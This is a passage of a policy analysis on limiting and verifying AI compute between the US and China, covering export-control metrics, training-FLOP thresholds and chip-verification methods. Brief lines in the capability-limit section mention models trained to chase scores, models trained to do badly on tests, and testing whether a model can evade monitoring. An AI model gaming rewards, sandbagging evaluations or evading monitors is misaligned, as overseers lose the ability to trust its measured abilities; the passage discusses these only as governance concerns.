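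The case for including supplier controls is that the field has long done so. Péczeli counts export controls as informal arms control, and few people would leave the MTCR out of a history of the field. SIPRI distinguishes export controls, which have traditionally applied to every recipient and served common aims such as non-proliferation, from trade sanctions, which single out one state to change its behaviour. The chip controls fit neither description well. They concentrate on China and a few other countries under arms embargoes, but they don't specify what change in behaviour would end them. They most resemble a strategic embargo like CoCom. Chips for Peace and the Secure Chips Agreement would be much closer to arms control, because the target could accept obligations and get something in return.

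An embargo might still stabilise the rivalry, because a larger American lead gives Washington longer to respond if China makes a sudden advance. But the same lead gives China less time to respond to an American advance, and in Gan's model a mutual pause depends on both sides having enough time. A very effective embargo would leave China unable to answer an American breakout, so China would have little reason to trust any agreement to hold back.

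China was already pursuing self-sufficiency and subsidising its chip industry years before 2022, but the embargo has probably made that effort more urgent and easier to justify at home. Huawei is building a research centre for chipmaking equipment with about 30,000 employees, many of them recruited from companies such as ASML and Applied Materials. Self-sufficiency could also make a later reciprocal limit harder to check, because outsiders can estimate China's stock of AI chips fairly well while most of them come from TSMC or Nvidia, but much less well once Chinese factories make them with Chinese machines.

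Governments can also trade export controls for concessions. The H20 episode of 2025 showed that Washington would make such a trade. Lind and Mastanduno are right that these deals undermine the controls' military purpose, but a reciprocal limit on chips would require one. The MATCH Act would make that deal harder to reach by writing the equipment controls into law. A president who wanted to offer China some relief from them in return for a limit on chips would first have to persuade Congress.

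## Setting the limit and keeping it current

A chip agreement between rivals or among suppliers has to state its limit as a number, and the unit determines what each side can build under it. Even a well-chosen number soon goes out of date. As chips improve, companies press governments to raise it, while better algorithms give governments a reason to lower it.

### Choosing a unit

The simplest unit is the chip. Inspectors can count chips without knowing how fast they are, but a count treats old and new chips alike. Nvidia's B200, a successor to the H100, does about 2.3 times as many operations a second, so a country that replaced every H100 with a B200 would more than double its capacity without changing the count. The B200 is also two large pieces of silicon in one package, and a government near its limit would have an incentive to count that as one chip.

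US export rules measure performance instead, using total processing performance:

TPP = operations per second (in trillions) × bit length of each operation

The rules use the chip's theoretical peak speed and count a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. An H100 can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and multiplying 989 by the bit length, 16, gives about 15,800.

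The main threshold is a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025). The same rule covers chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more if their performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the silicon in square millimetres, is at least 5.92. An H100, with 814 square millimetres of silicon, has a density of about 19.4. The Bureau of Industry and Security introduced the density measure in October 2023 to stop buyers from linking many small chips. If a designer cut the H100 into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of about 3,950, which is below the main threshold, but the rule would still cover it because its density would be unchanged.

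Nvidia's H20 still fell just under the limits. It had a TPP of 2,368, and the lowest tier of control for a chip of its density began at 2,400. It also had faster memory than the H100. Memory speed matters a great deal for running a finished model, but TPP doesn't include it. In its January 2026 policy on sales to China, the Bureau of Industry and Security added a limit on memory bandwidth. Case-by-case review now applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Officials seem to have set these limits to fit chips already on sale, since AMD's MI325X, one of the policy's two example products, has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes a second.

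A limit on aggregate TPP, the total TPP of every chip serving one user, restricts how many chips someone can buy, which a per-chip limit does not. The US rule of November 2026 on rented computing sets its threshold at an aggregate TPP of 12 million. That equals about 760 H100s at 15,800 TPP each, and The Vanguard USA reports a rounder figure of 750 H100s or H200s. The rule counts the two chips as equal because they have the same processor, although the H200's larger and faster memory lets it run large models faster.

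The limit can also be expressed in H100-equivalents, a more familiar unit, by dividing aggregate TPP by 15,800, but the parties would have to agree on that conversion. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity measured in 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks on their own) grew 4.6-fold. If that gap came from better chips and persisted, two countries at a fixed ceiling in arithmetic could run about three-quarters more agents each year by replacing old chips.

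Electric power is easier for outsiders to estimate. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 megawatts with about 10,000 H100s, or one kilowatt each, so a million of them would draw about a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. But a fixed power limit permits more computation as newer chips do more per watt. A B200 does about 60% more work than an H100 for the same electricity.

Total training FLOP is closer to what governments fear, but only the developer's records show it, and the parties would have to define what counts as a single training run. A developer could take a model trained just under the limit, train it further and call this a new run. Scher and colleagues address this with a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of existing models.

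### From a stock of chips to a training run

Converting a limit on chips into a limit on training takes one multiplication:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds

Suppose a country is allowed to own one million H100-equivalents and puts all of them on a single training run for 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds. An H100 peaks at about 10^15 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, and a large run might achieve 40% of that because chips wait for data and for each other. The total is 10^6 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6, or about 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

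A run of 10^26 FLOP over the same 100 days needs about 29,000 H100s, so the million-chip ceiling would allow nearly 35 such runs at once.

These figures could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Training in 8-bit arithmetic would nearly double what each chip can do, while breakdowns and slow links between sites would reduce it. Hardly any country would take every chip away from its customers for 100 days. A ceiling on chips slows a given run but does not prevent it, because a developer can use fewer chips for longer. With 10,000 H100s, the 10^26 run would take about 290 days.

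By the same arithmetic, a Chinese company renting 760 H100s, just under the US threshold for rentals, could train with about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days. In five months it could match the roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP that Scher and colleagues give for DeepSeek-R1.

### Four proposed training limits

Koopmanschap and Barten list the limits in four proposals from 2025: the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, *Building the Pause Button* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre. The last column of the table below uses the assumptions of the worked example.

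| Proposal | Bans runs above (FLOP) | Requires a licence or monitoring above (FLOP) | H100s needed to reach the ban in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | 290 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | none given | 2,900 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | 290,000 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | 290,000 |

The thousandfold spread reflects what each proposal is meant to stop at least as much as disagreement about when AI becomes dangerous. Scher and colleagues want to halt progress, so their limit has to be below existing models. Their examples include DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, the latter at about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. They argue that nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous and that setting the limit too high would do far more harm than setting it too low. They also expect that, by the time a treaty took effect, better algorithms and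 data would make a model trained with 10^24 FLOP more capable than it would be today. When the two highest proposals appeared, a ban at 10^27 FLOP was above any publicly known training run. It would have left existing products legal, with licences for the larger ones, and stopped only the next generation.

The practical limit on a training run can differ from the stated one, because it depends on how much computing power the agreement allows. *A Narrow Path* also forbids computing faster than 10^19 FLOP per second, the peak speed of about 10,000 H100s. If that applies to the cluster doing the training, a run of 10^27 FLOP at 40% utilisation would take almost eight years, and the practical limit on a one-year run would be nearer 10^26. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues has a hardware limit that is too loose to enforce its approval threshold of 10^22 FLOP. The 16 H100s it allows outside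 monitored facilities could pass that threshold in only 18 days, though they would need about five years to reach the banned 10^24.

### How a fixed number ages

The United States had to keep revising a limit of this kind in the 1990s and early 2000s. It measured computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) and required a licence to sell the faster ones to countries such as China and Russia. From January 1996 the threshold was 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers there and 2,000 for military ones. President Clinton announced increases in July 1999, February 2000, August 2000 and January 2001, and President George W. Bush announced another in January 2002, to 190,000 MTOPS for both groups. The civilian threshold rose 27-fold in six years, doubling about every 15 months.

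Ordinary products kept overtaking the threshold. In 1999, Apple used the export restrictions to advertise a desktop computer, the Power Mac G4. Buyers could also link several legal machines into a cluster faster than any single machine they were allowed to buy. Congress, worried that the president was relaxing the controls too far, required 180 days' notice before an increase in the threshold took effect and later cut this to 60. Under the longer notice period, the White House twice announced a new increase at about the time the previous one took effect.

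Those officials raised the threshold because there was little point in controlling a computer that anyone could buy. A chip ceiling will face the same commercial pressure, but if its purpose is to keep both countries from reaching a dangerous capability, it may need to fall as algorithms improve.

It is uncertain how fast the limit would need to fall. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. It therefore halved about every 16 months, compared with the nine months that Lamberth and Scharre cite for the same test over a slightly longer period. Efficiency seems to have improved faster for language models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates, all of about three- to fourfold a year. Ho,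 Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate about sixfold a year. They put many tests on one scale so that they can compare models that were never given the same test.

Some estimates are much higher. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* measures the compute needed to reach a level that someone else has already reached, which is the relevant measure for a rival that is behind. The title's figure is an outlier, and a participant in the discussion found drops of 16- to 26-fold more reasonable, though perhaps slightly high.

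The table shows how many H100s a developer would need, over 100 days, to match what 10^26 FLOP achieves now.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold (image recognition, 2012–2019) | 29,000 | 17,000 | 10,000 |
| 3-fold | 29,000 | 9,600 | 3,200 |
| 6-fold | 29,000 | 4,800 | 800 |
| 60-fold | 29,000 | 480 | 8 |

If algorithms improve sixfold a year, a run that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two. By then it would need 800 chips, only slightly more than the 760 that a Chinese company can now rent without triggering the US rule. After one year, a country with a million H100-equivalents could do what would take 2.1 × 10^28 FLOP with today's algorithms, and after two years, what would take 1.2 × 10^29. To cancel that gain, it would have to cut its stock to 167,000 after one year and 28,000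 after two. It is hard to imagine either government agreeing to such cuts.

The calculation assumes that a ceiling would not slow algorithmic progress, but it might, since researchers need compute to test ideas. Other evidence suggests that sixfold may already be too low. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI is helping with the research. Task performance is not the same as training efficiency, but if efficiency also began improving at twice the pace, the gain would be 36-fold a year, and the figures in the table's last column would be reached a year early.

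Anthropic has since given the clearest sign that the published limits are becoming outdated. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. A ban at 10^27 would have stopped none of those. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, warned that a 10^26 threshold in domestic law would also miss capable models. McCandlish said that Anthropic had been recommending 10^25 for large developers since June, although it expected the lower threshold to cover more of its own models than of most competitors'.

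In *backslashN's Shortform*, a short LessWrong post, backslashN (2026) called this "really bad news" for most proposed agreements that rely on verifying compute. Plan A, for instance, treats published algorithms as safe because only monitored clusters are big enough to exploit them. A reply pointed out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more. That is fair, but a million-chip ceiling still wouldn't work as a limit on training, because it leaves so much room for runs of the size Anthropic described. Negotiators who want to limit training would need a separate rule.

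### Limiting capability instead

If hardware becomes a less accurate proxy over time, an agreement could instead limit what models can do. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a version of this for AI companies, based on how well a model predicts text (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Its loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next, and perplexity is *e* raised to the loss. Lower values of both mean better predictions. Developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they could monitor AI well enough to meet a stated milestone. A more efficient algorithm would reach that limit with less compute, but the limit would still apply.

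Mint's *Explained* lists the problems with perplexity that Pachocki concedes. Companies measure it on different text, and it doesn't correspond to any task people care about. Nobody knows the lowest possible loss, and near that floor a small improvement could mean a large jump in intelligence. Most seriously, perplexity misses progress made after pretraining, such as teaching a model to reason step by step.

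Kaplan's reply, reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, shows how much a limit on loss would miss. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had the same loss, about 0.904, and o3 had 0.902. On an index that Anthropic uses to combine many benchmarks, GPT-4o scored 127, o1 142.5 and o3 149. GPT-4.5 had a much better loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the stronger o3. Developers under such a limit would put more effort into reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, and badly designed rewards can train it to chase scores. Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including benchmarks of finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and outside auditors working inside the companies.

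These ideas work better for companies that accept auditors than for rival states. To enforce a capability limit, the United States and China would have to test each other's best models, including military ones. Either could submit a weaker model or train one to do badly on the tests. Models are also easier to hide than chips, because they can be stored as files, while chips need a building.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Dean and Larsen, who both worked on *AI 2027*, propose limiting the share of computing time that companies spend on making models more capable. Companies would log every job on their chips and publish that share, which falls from 66% to 20% in the paper's example. The limit would slow research without taking chips away from customers, so companies would lose less revenue than under a ceiling. The obvious way to cheat is to record research as work for customers.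 Dean and Larsen admit that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, but think additional measures could keep the error to about 6% even if companies try to deceive the auditors. If that means 6% of all computing, the error in a stock of a million H100-equivalents would be 60,000, twice what a training run of 10^26 FLOP needs.

### Revising a hardware limit

A hardware limit is easier to check, so the parties may prefer to keep one and revise it. They could avoid voting on each revision by indexing the limit to a published statistic. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A million-chip ceiling indexed to this trend would rise to 2.5 million after one year and 6.25 million after two. Industry would like that, but with algorithms improving sixfold a year, the effective ceiling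 would rise 15-fold a year. The two countries also buy so many of the world's chips that they could raise their own ceiling by buying more.

A training limit tied to an index of algorithmic efficiency would fall as algorithms improved, as it should, and the scale that Ho and colleagues built is a plausible starting point for the index. But estimates of threefold and sixfold annual gains imply cutting the limit 9-fold and 36-fold after two years, so most of the negotiation would be over which estimate to use. The index would also depend on public results, so a developer could keep it low by not disclosing its best models.

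A technical committee could use private evidence and judgment. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, a technical body coordinates the restrictions under an Executive Council. The council starts with only the United States and China because a limit is easier to change when few governments have to approve the change. Two members can still deadlock, and Russia's vetoes in Wassenaar show how long one member can hold up a list. A committee would also struggle to get the evidence. Even though Anthropic had invited METR, it redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Under a treaty, a government would have to report its laboratories' best discoveries to a rival, knowing that the reports would lead to a lower limit.

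The parties could instead write the revisions into the agreement, as the naval powers did with their scrapping timetable. A training limit might fall by a fixed factor every January unless both governments agreed to a different figure. The default matters because, if the old limit stayed in force until both sides approved a new one, a government that benefited from it could keep it by prolonging the talks. With an automatic cut, delay would hurt the government that wanted a higher limit.

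If the limit drops on a schedule each January, developers have a reason to start their biggest runs in December, so each new limit would have to apply to runs already in progress. The schedule may also rest on a wrong forecast of algorithmic progress. If the limit falls sixfold a year and algorithms improve only threefold, after two years the limit will be four times stricter than the negotiators intended, and the government most constrained by it may prefer to leave the agreement. A committee that could slow the cuts with both members' consent would give that government a place to raise its complaint before leaving.

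## Verifying the limit

Suppose the United States and China have each agreed to keep no more than a million H100-equivalents. Neither will hold to that for long without evidence that the other has counted all of its chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits verification into confirming that what a country has declared is accurate and allowed, and confirming that it has left nothing out. A government that wants to cheat will exploit whichever check is easiest to evade, so the system's reliability depends largely on its weakest check, which for a ceiling on chips is the search for undeclared ones.

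### The opening declaration

Every company or agency that owns AI chips would report their number, models, locations and serial numbers to its own government. Each government would combine these reports into a register and share it with the other side. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think a chip register is highly feasible and would take less than a year to set up. They take their definition of an AI chip from US export rules. Owners of a few chips could be exempt, as they would be under the 16-chip allowance in the treaty Scher and colleagues drafted.

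Something similar already exists on a small scale. Data centres with a standing US authorisation to receive controlled chips must keep inventory logs and report twice a year, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026).

The chips already in use will be the hardest to account for, because there are millions of them and no government has tracked them centrally. But only a few companies sell such chips, and their records list the first buyers. Scher and colleagues expect that even classified government programmes bought theirs through some traceable channel. This is more convincing for Nvidia's chips than for any that Huawei delivers to a Chinese military laboratory, because Huawei may keep the sale as secret as the laboratory does.

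Declaring ownership is not very intrusive. As Baker and colleagues point out, a list of data centres is much less useful to a competitor than the models and code inside them. A rival could use the list to choose military targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union accepted that risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were.

The register also has to account for broken chips. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where operators replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, a country with a million chips would replace about 4,500 a year. If owners only had to report that a chip was broken, they could falsely report working chips and move them to a secret site, so inspectors would want to watch the broken chips being destroyed.

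### Following new chips from the factory

New chips are easier to track than old ones. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 plants that fabricate cutting-edge AI chips. Inspectors there could keep accounts much as nuclear inspectors do for uranium, because whatever enters a plant has to leave it, stay in stock or become scrap.

Because several companies contribute to each chip, inspectors can compare one company's accounts with another's. Each Nvidia B200 contains two logic dies and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so a packaging plant that reports 100,000 finished B200s should have received at least 200,000 dies and 800,000 stacks. If the three memory makers report sending it 900,000 stacks for that product, inspectors would ask about the other 100,000, which are enough for 12,500 more chips. Some would have been scrapped, so inspectors would have to count the scrap too. They would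 then record the serial numbers of finished chips and watch the plant's gates, as American inspectors did at the Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk.

Koopmanschap and Barten think a system of this kind is technically sufficient today. If it failed, governments could still halt production at the few plants involved. But they deliberately leave out the politics, which would be difficult. Most of these plants are in Taiwan and South Korea, which would not be parties to a bargain between Washington and Beijing. Taipei seems very unlikely to admit Chinese officials to TSMC's production lines. Inspectors from an international agency or a neutral country would have a better chance of being admitted.

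Chinese plants pose a different problem, because a known factory could understate its output. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for frontier AI chips infeasible for now, since it would be too large and complex. Outsiders don't know how many working AI chips SMIC gets from each wafer, so they can't infer its production from its size or its purchases of machines. Someone would have to count the chips at the end of the production line.

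Chips become harder to follow once they leave the factory. Nvidia sells some directly to large customers, while others pass through server builders such as Dell and Super Micro, a few big distributors and many small resellers. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that auditors pick a random sample of chips and compare the export licence, invoice, shipping papers and warehouse receipt for each. The exporter, an accredited auditor or BIS could do this without entering a data centre. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method's effectiveness as low, because sellers can forge documents and hide behind layers of companies.

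An agreement could avoid much of this trouble by letting manufacturers ship AI chips only to registered sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, which rates 20 mechanisms from deployable to speculative, classes chip registers as near-term and analysis of customs data as usable now. Customs data can reveal which countries smuggled chips pass through.

### Confirming that the chips are where the register says

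Avellar and Grunewald compiled methods that the United States could introduce within about a year to enforce its export controls, and expect some to help monitor a future international agreement. The table gives their ratings of the methods that confirm location.

| Method | Who does it | Maturity | Effectiveness | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | BIS or accredited auditors | Established | High | Invasive |
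| Remote inspection by fixed cameras | BIS or accredited auditors | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive, but only during setup |
| Video walkthrough | Auditors give directions, staff carry the camera | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Random return requests | BIS or auditors choose chips, owners ship them | Novel | High | Relatively invasive |
| Signal-delay measurement | Chip makers provide the software and servers, owners respond | Novel | High | Not invasive |

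A "high" rating means that even a well-funded, state-backed buyer would find the method hard to evade. Avellar and Grunewald base the ratings on their own judgement, not on tests, and some look too high for a contest between governments.

In an on-site inspection, the owner first sends an inventory with serial numbers and a map of the racks. Inspectors then choose chips at random and look for them. The necessary sample is surprisingly small. If a fraction *f* of the listed chips is missing, the chance that a random sample of *n* includes at least one of them is about

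1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If 5% of the chips on a site's list are missing, checking 59 listed chips at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If 1% are missing, the same chance requires checking about 300. These numbers hardly depend on whether the site has 10,000 chips or a million. Sampling from the list can't reveal unlisted chips, though, and those matter just as much under a ceiling. Inspectors should also pick racks at random and check that every chip in them is on the list.

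Serial numbers alone are weak evidence. US prosecutors have alleged that smugglers staged non-working replica servers with copied labels for an inspection. Inspectors should therefore test some machines while they are running, and ideally verify the chip's identity with a test that relies on the secret key inside it.

Cameras cost less than repeated visits. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, already uses cameras in tamper-evident containers. Avellar and Grunewald worry that an owner could replace the live picture with AI-generated video. To make this harder, they would place each camera in view of another, give the auditor control of the encrypted stream and have the auditor ask staff to do unscripted things, such as holding up a code. They also suggest laser scanners that detect movement around the racks, because an owner would then have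 to fake both the video and the scanner data at once.

Under a return request, the owner would have 24 to 48 hours to ship a particular chip to a nearby embassy, consulate or trade office. By the sampling formula, 300 requests would probably expose a country that had moved 1% of its registered chips out of reach. That is a small number compared with the 4,500 chips that a country with a million chips replaces every year. A single failure would prove little, since chips do get lost, but several would justify a visit. The method shows that a chip exists and is within a day or two's travel, but not which building it came from.

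These proposals assume that the American government is checking foreign buyers. An auditor paid by Nvidia and accredited by Washington would not reassure Beijing about data centres in Virginia. Under a reciprocal limit, each side would need the same inspection rights on the other's territory. The two governments could inspect each other directly, as Washington and Moscow did, or leave the work to an agency like the IAEA.

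### Measuring distance by signal delay

Signal-delay measurement relies on the fact that nothing travels faster than light. In optical fibre, light covers about 200,000 kilometres a second, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. If a trusted server sends a chip a question and times the answer, the signal has gone there and back, so

maximum distance = ½ × round-trip time × signal speed

If a chip answers a server after one millisecond, it is within 100 kilometres of that server. Each measurement defines a circle around the server that made it, and the chip must be somewhere in the area where all the circles overlap.

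Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, used network round-trip times to check the location of a rented Nvidia B200. Of the 169 measuring points around the world that responded, they discarded one whose reading was physically impossible. The other 168 placed the machine within 44 kilometres of its supposed data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations tested. The nearest measuring point had a round trip of 0.79 milliseconds, which means the machine was at most 79 kilometres away from it. Precision depends heavily on having a measuring point near the machine. A test with 30 measuring points, none of them close, produced no circle smaller than 3,168 kilometres in radius and could not rule out Reykjavik for a machine supposedly in Sofia.

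A fast reply is good evidence that a chip is close, because its owner can't shorten the time light needs to travel. The owner can delay a reply, though, so a slow one doesn't show where the chip is. The rules of a register would therefore have to require each chip to answer quickly from its listed site and make a slow reply grounds for an inspection.

Avellar and Grunewald nevertheless warn that owners could shorten response times with private fibre and fast connections. This would mislead a system that estimates distance from typical internet delays, since ordinary traffic takes detours, but the formula's distance limit still holds if it uses the right speed. Microwave links carry signals at nearly the speed of light, 50% faster than fibre. If the government being inspected could build one, a cautious inspector would allow 150 kilometres per millisecond instead of 100.

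The server also has to verify which chip is answering, or the owner could leave a decoy at the listed site and move the real chip. Current designs identify the chip by a secret key stored inside it. Tee and Happel (2026) warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access might extract the key using an ion beam or a laser microscope. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* replies, in effect, that even a government could hardly do this to thousands of chips one by one. That is reassuring for imported chips but less so for chips a country makes itself, because its factories could keep a copy of every key.

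Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by tiny physical differences that arise in manufacturing. Their program makes many parts of the chip race to increase a shared counter and records their order, which differs from chip to chip. The inspector sends a random number that changes the race, so the owner can't replay an old answer. On 24 Nvidia H200s, one run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and taking the better of two runs was right every time. Even if accuracy held among a million chips, one run on each would misidentify about 12,000. Tee and Happel haven't yet tested whether the fingerprint survives ageing, transport or changes in temperature.

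Timing is a bigger problem, because each run takes about 2.9 seconds and the owner might speed it up by overclocking the chip. A gain of just 1% would save 29 milliseconds, enough to hide 2,900 kilometres of distance. The method could confirm a chip's identity during a visit, but it can't yet be part of the distance measurement.

Alpay and Alpay also combine a fingerprint with timing and argue that this defeats decoys. But their timing signals reached the host computer's network port, not the chip itself, so a decoy computer could answer them while the real chip supplied the fingerprint from far away.

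Signal-delay checks would be cheap. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million for the software and $2.5–12.5 million a year for the servers. Nvidia is developing its own version, reportedly for its Blackwell chips first. But a chip can't respond while it is in a crate or disconnected from the network, as many military computers are. A bigger problem for a ceiling is that only registered chips respond.

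### Checking what the chips are used for

If an agreement limits only the number of chips, verifiers can skip checking what the chips run, since each registered chip counts the same regardless of its use. Baker and colleagues point out that narrower rules generally let verifiers leave out steps. Checking what chips run is the most intrusive step because it can expose models, code and customers' data.

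Rented chips are a partial exception. If the ceiling counts them against the country whose companies use them, auditors need to know how much each customer rents. Avellar and Grunewald describe audits in which a cloud provider compiles each customer's usage and billing records. They rate these audits as novel, moderately effective and relatively invasive. Providers would also have to share information with each other, because a customer could split its orders among several of them.

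A limit on training runs requires far more verification, because inspectors would have to account for almost everything the chips did. At the utilisation assumed earlier, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 29,000 H100s for 100 days. For a country with a million H100s, that is less than 1% of a year's chip time, so a violation could go undetected if inspectors left even 1% unexplained.

Baker and colleagues describe three technical ways to narrow that gap: security features in the chips, devices that tap the data passing between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. Inspectors could also rerun random pieces of a declared training run on a separate computer to check whether they get the same result. None of this is ready for use against a determined government. Taps that capture all the traffic would require new networking hardware, and developers might be able to fake the records that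 inspectors rerun. Software can already recognise AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, but nobody has systematically tested it on operators trying to disguise their work.

Counting operations inside the chip would be more direct. The H100 already has counters that do this, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and owners can access them through the chip's built-in software. One proposed design would scatter 10,000 small security circuits across the chip, using less than 1% of its transistors. Each circuit would shut down its part of the chip unless the regulator renewed a licence. As of April 2026, no one had built such a chip and tested its security by attacking it. Leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop one, and the chips would take another four years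 to become widespread.

Baker and colleagues also doubt the security of anything built into the chip. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had a high official certification. Manufacturers usually can't repair a flaw in finished hardware, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Scher and Thiergart prefer to put a separate secure processor beside the existing chip, inside an enclosure that would destroy the chip if someone opened it. They think engineers could develop this in one to two years, then mass-produce and install it in about one more year.

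Under another, simpler proposal, operators would divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and only a slow connection to the outside. The slow link could carry the text that a finished model produces, but not the much larger volume of data that chips exchange during training. Inspectors would check cables and switches without reading any code. However, researchers keep finding ways to train with less communication, which weakens this approach. By April 2026, start-ups had trained models of up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections, though frontier models are far larger.

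### Finding undeclared data centres

All the methods above except production tracking start from chips that someone has declared, so they could miss undeclared ones. The IAEA had this problem in Iraq before the 1991 Gulf War, when it concentrated on declared facilities and missed a secret weapons programme. It now considers everything it knows about a country's nuclear capabilities, and chip inspectors would need to do the same for a country's chips.

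A large data centre is hard to hide mainly because it produces so much heat. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably find facilities above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents. A facility of that size could fit in a building of 2,000 square metres, but it would need large water-cooled equipment. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so an array of cooling towers beside a small building is unusual.

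The odds of detecting a data centre fall quickly below 10 megawatts. A data centre with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same air-cooled units as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container. The 10-megawatt estimate rests on a single open-source project that used software to classify satellite images. The software recognised every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and none below. Intelligence agencies can probably do better, but nobody outside them knows by how much. Scher and Thiergart were more cautious. They thought detection might work if the concern were sites with more than 50,000 chips, but considered it less reliable than tracking the chips themselves.

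Electricity records provide a second signal, because data centres draw power steadily day and night. But so do smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines, and the US government has identified 137 such mines in the United States. A smaller site would be even harder to single out, since there are between 10,000 and 30,000 known data centres above a tenth of a megawatt. Reading the records requires the utility's cooperation, and an owner could avoid creating any by generating power on site. Scher and colleagues add that the transmission lines that very large sites need are visible in satellite images.

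These estimates assume that the owner isn't hiding anything. A government could put a data centre underground or inside a larger factory that already uses a lot of power and cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not rule out actively concealed sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the larger would be difficult to hide. They describe this part of their analysis as very uncertain.

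Subtracting known chips from total production gives a rough estimate of how many could be missing. The balance sheet breaks down the Epoch AI count cited earlier.

| Frontier AI chips worldwide | Millions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 20.2 | 100% |
| Traced to a known company | 15.7 | 78% |
| Remainder | 4.5 | 22% |
| – of which attributed to China | 1.12 | 6% |
| – of which smaller firms and unknown owners | 3.36 | 17% |

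Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace much of the remainder too, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster. It is not evidence that one exists, since most of these chips probably belong to universities, small cloud companies and ordinary businesses that nobody has listed.

A million chips is still a lot, nearly as many as the table attributes to China. If they were all H100s, 3% of them could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. Even if governments could find 98.5% of existing chips, as the AI Futures Project estimates, they would miss about 300,000.

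The bound is also less reliable than it looks. The total is an estimate, and a 5% error would amount to a million chips, as many as the unexplained remainder. Chips traced to an owner may also not be where investigators think they are. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house about 15% of the total, or 3 million chips. Its catalogue therefore gives no building for at least 12.7 million of the traced chips, and some may have been resold or smuggled elsewhere. The balance sheet also counts old and new chips alike, so it can't be used to determine how much computing power is missing.

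An agreement would make these numbers more accurate, because owners would have to declare their chips and manufacturers would have to open their sales records. The two governments could then compare declared chips with production and investigate any discrepancy. They would need the right to visit suspicious sites at short notice, as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. Chips in countries outside the agreement would remain a problem unless those countries also reported their chips.

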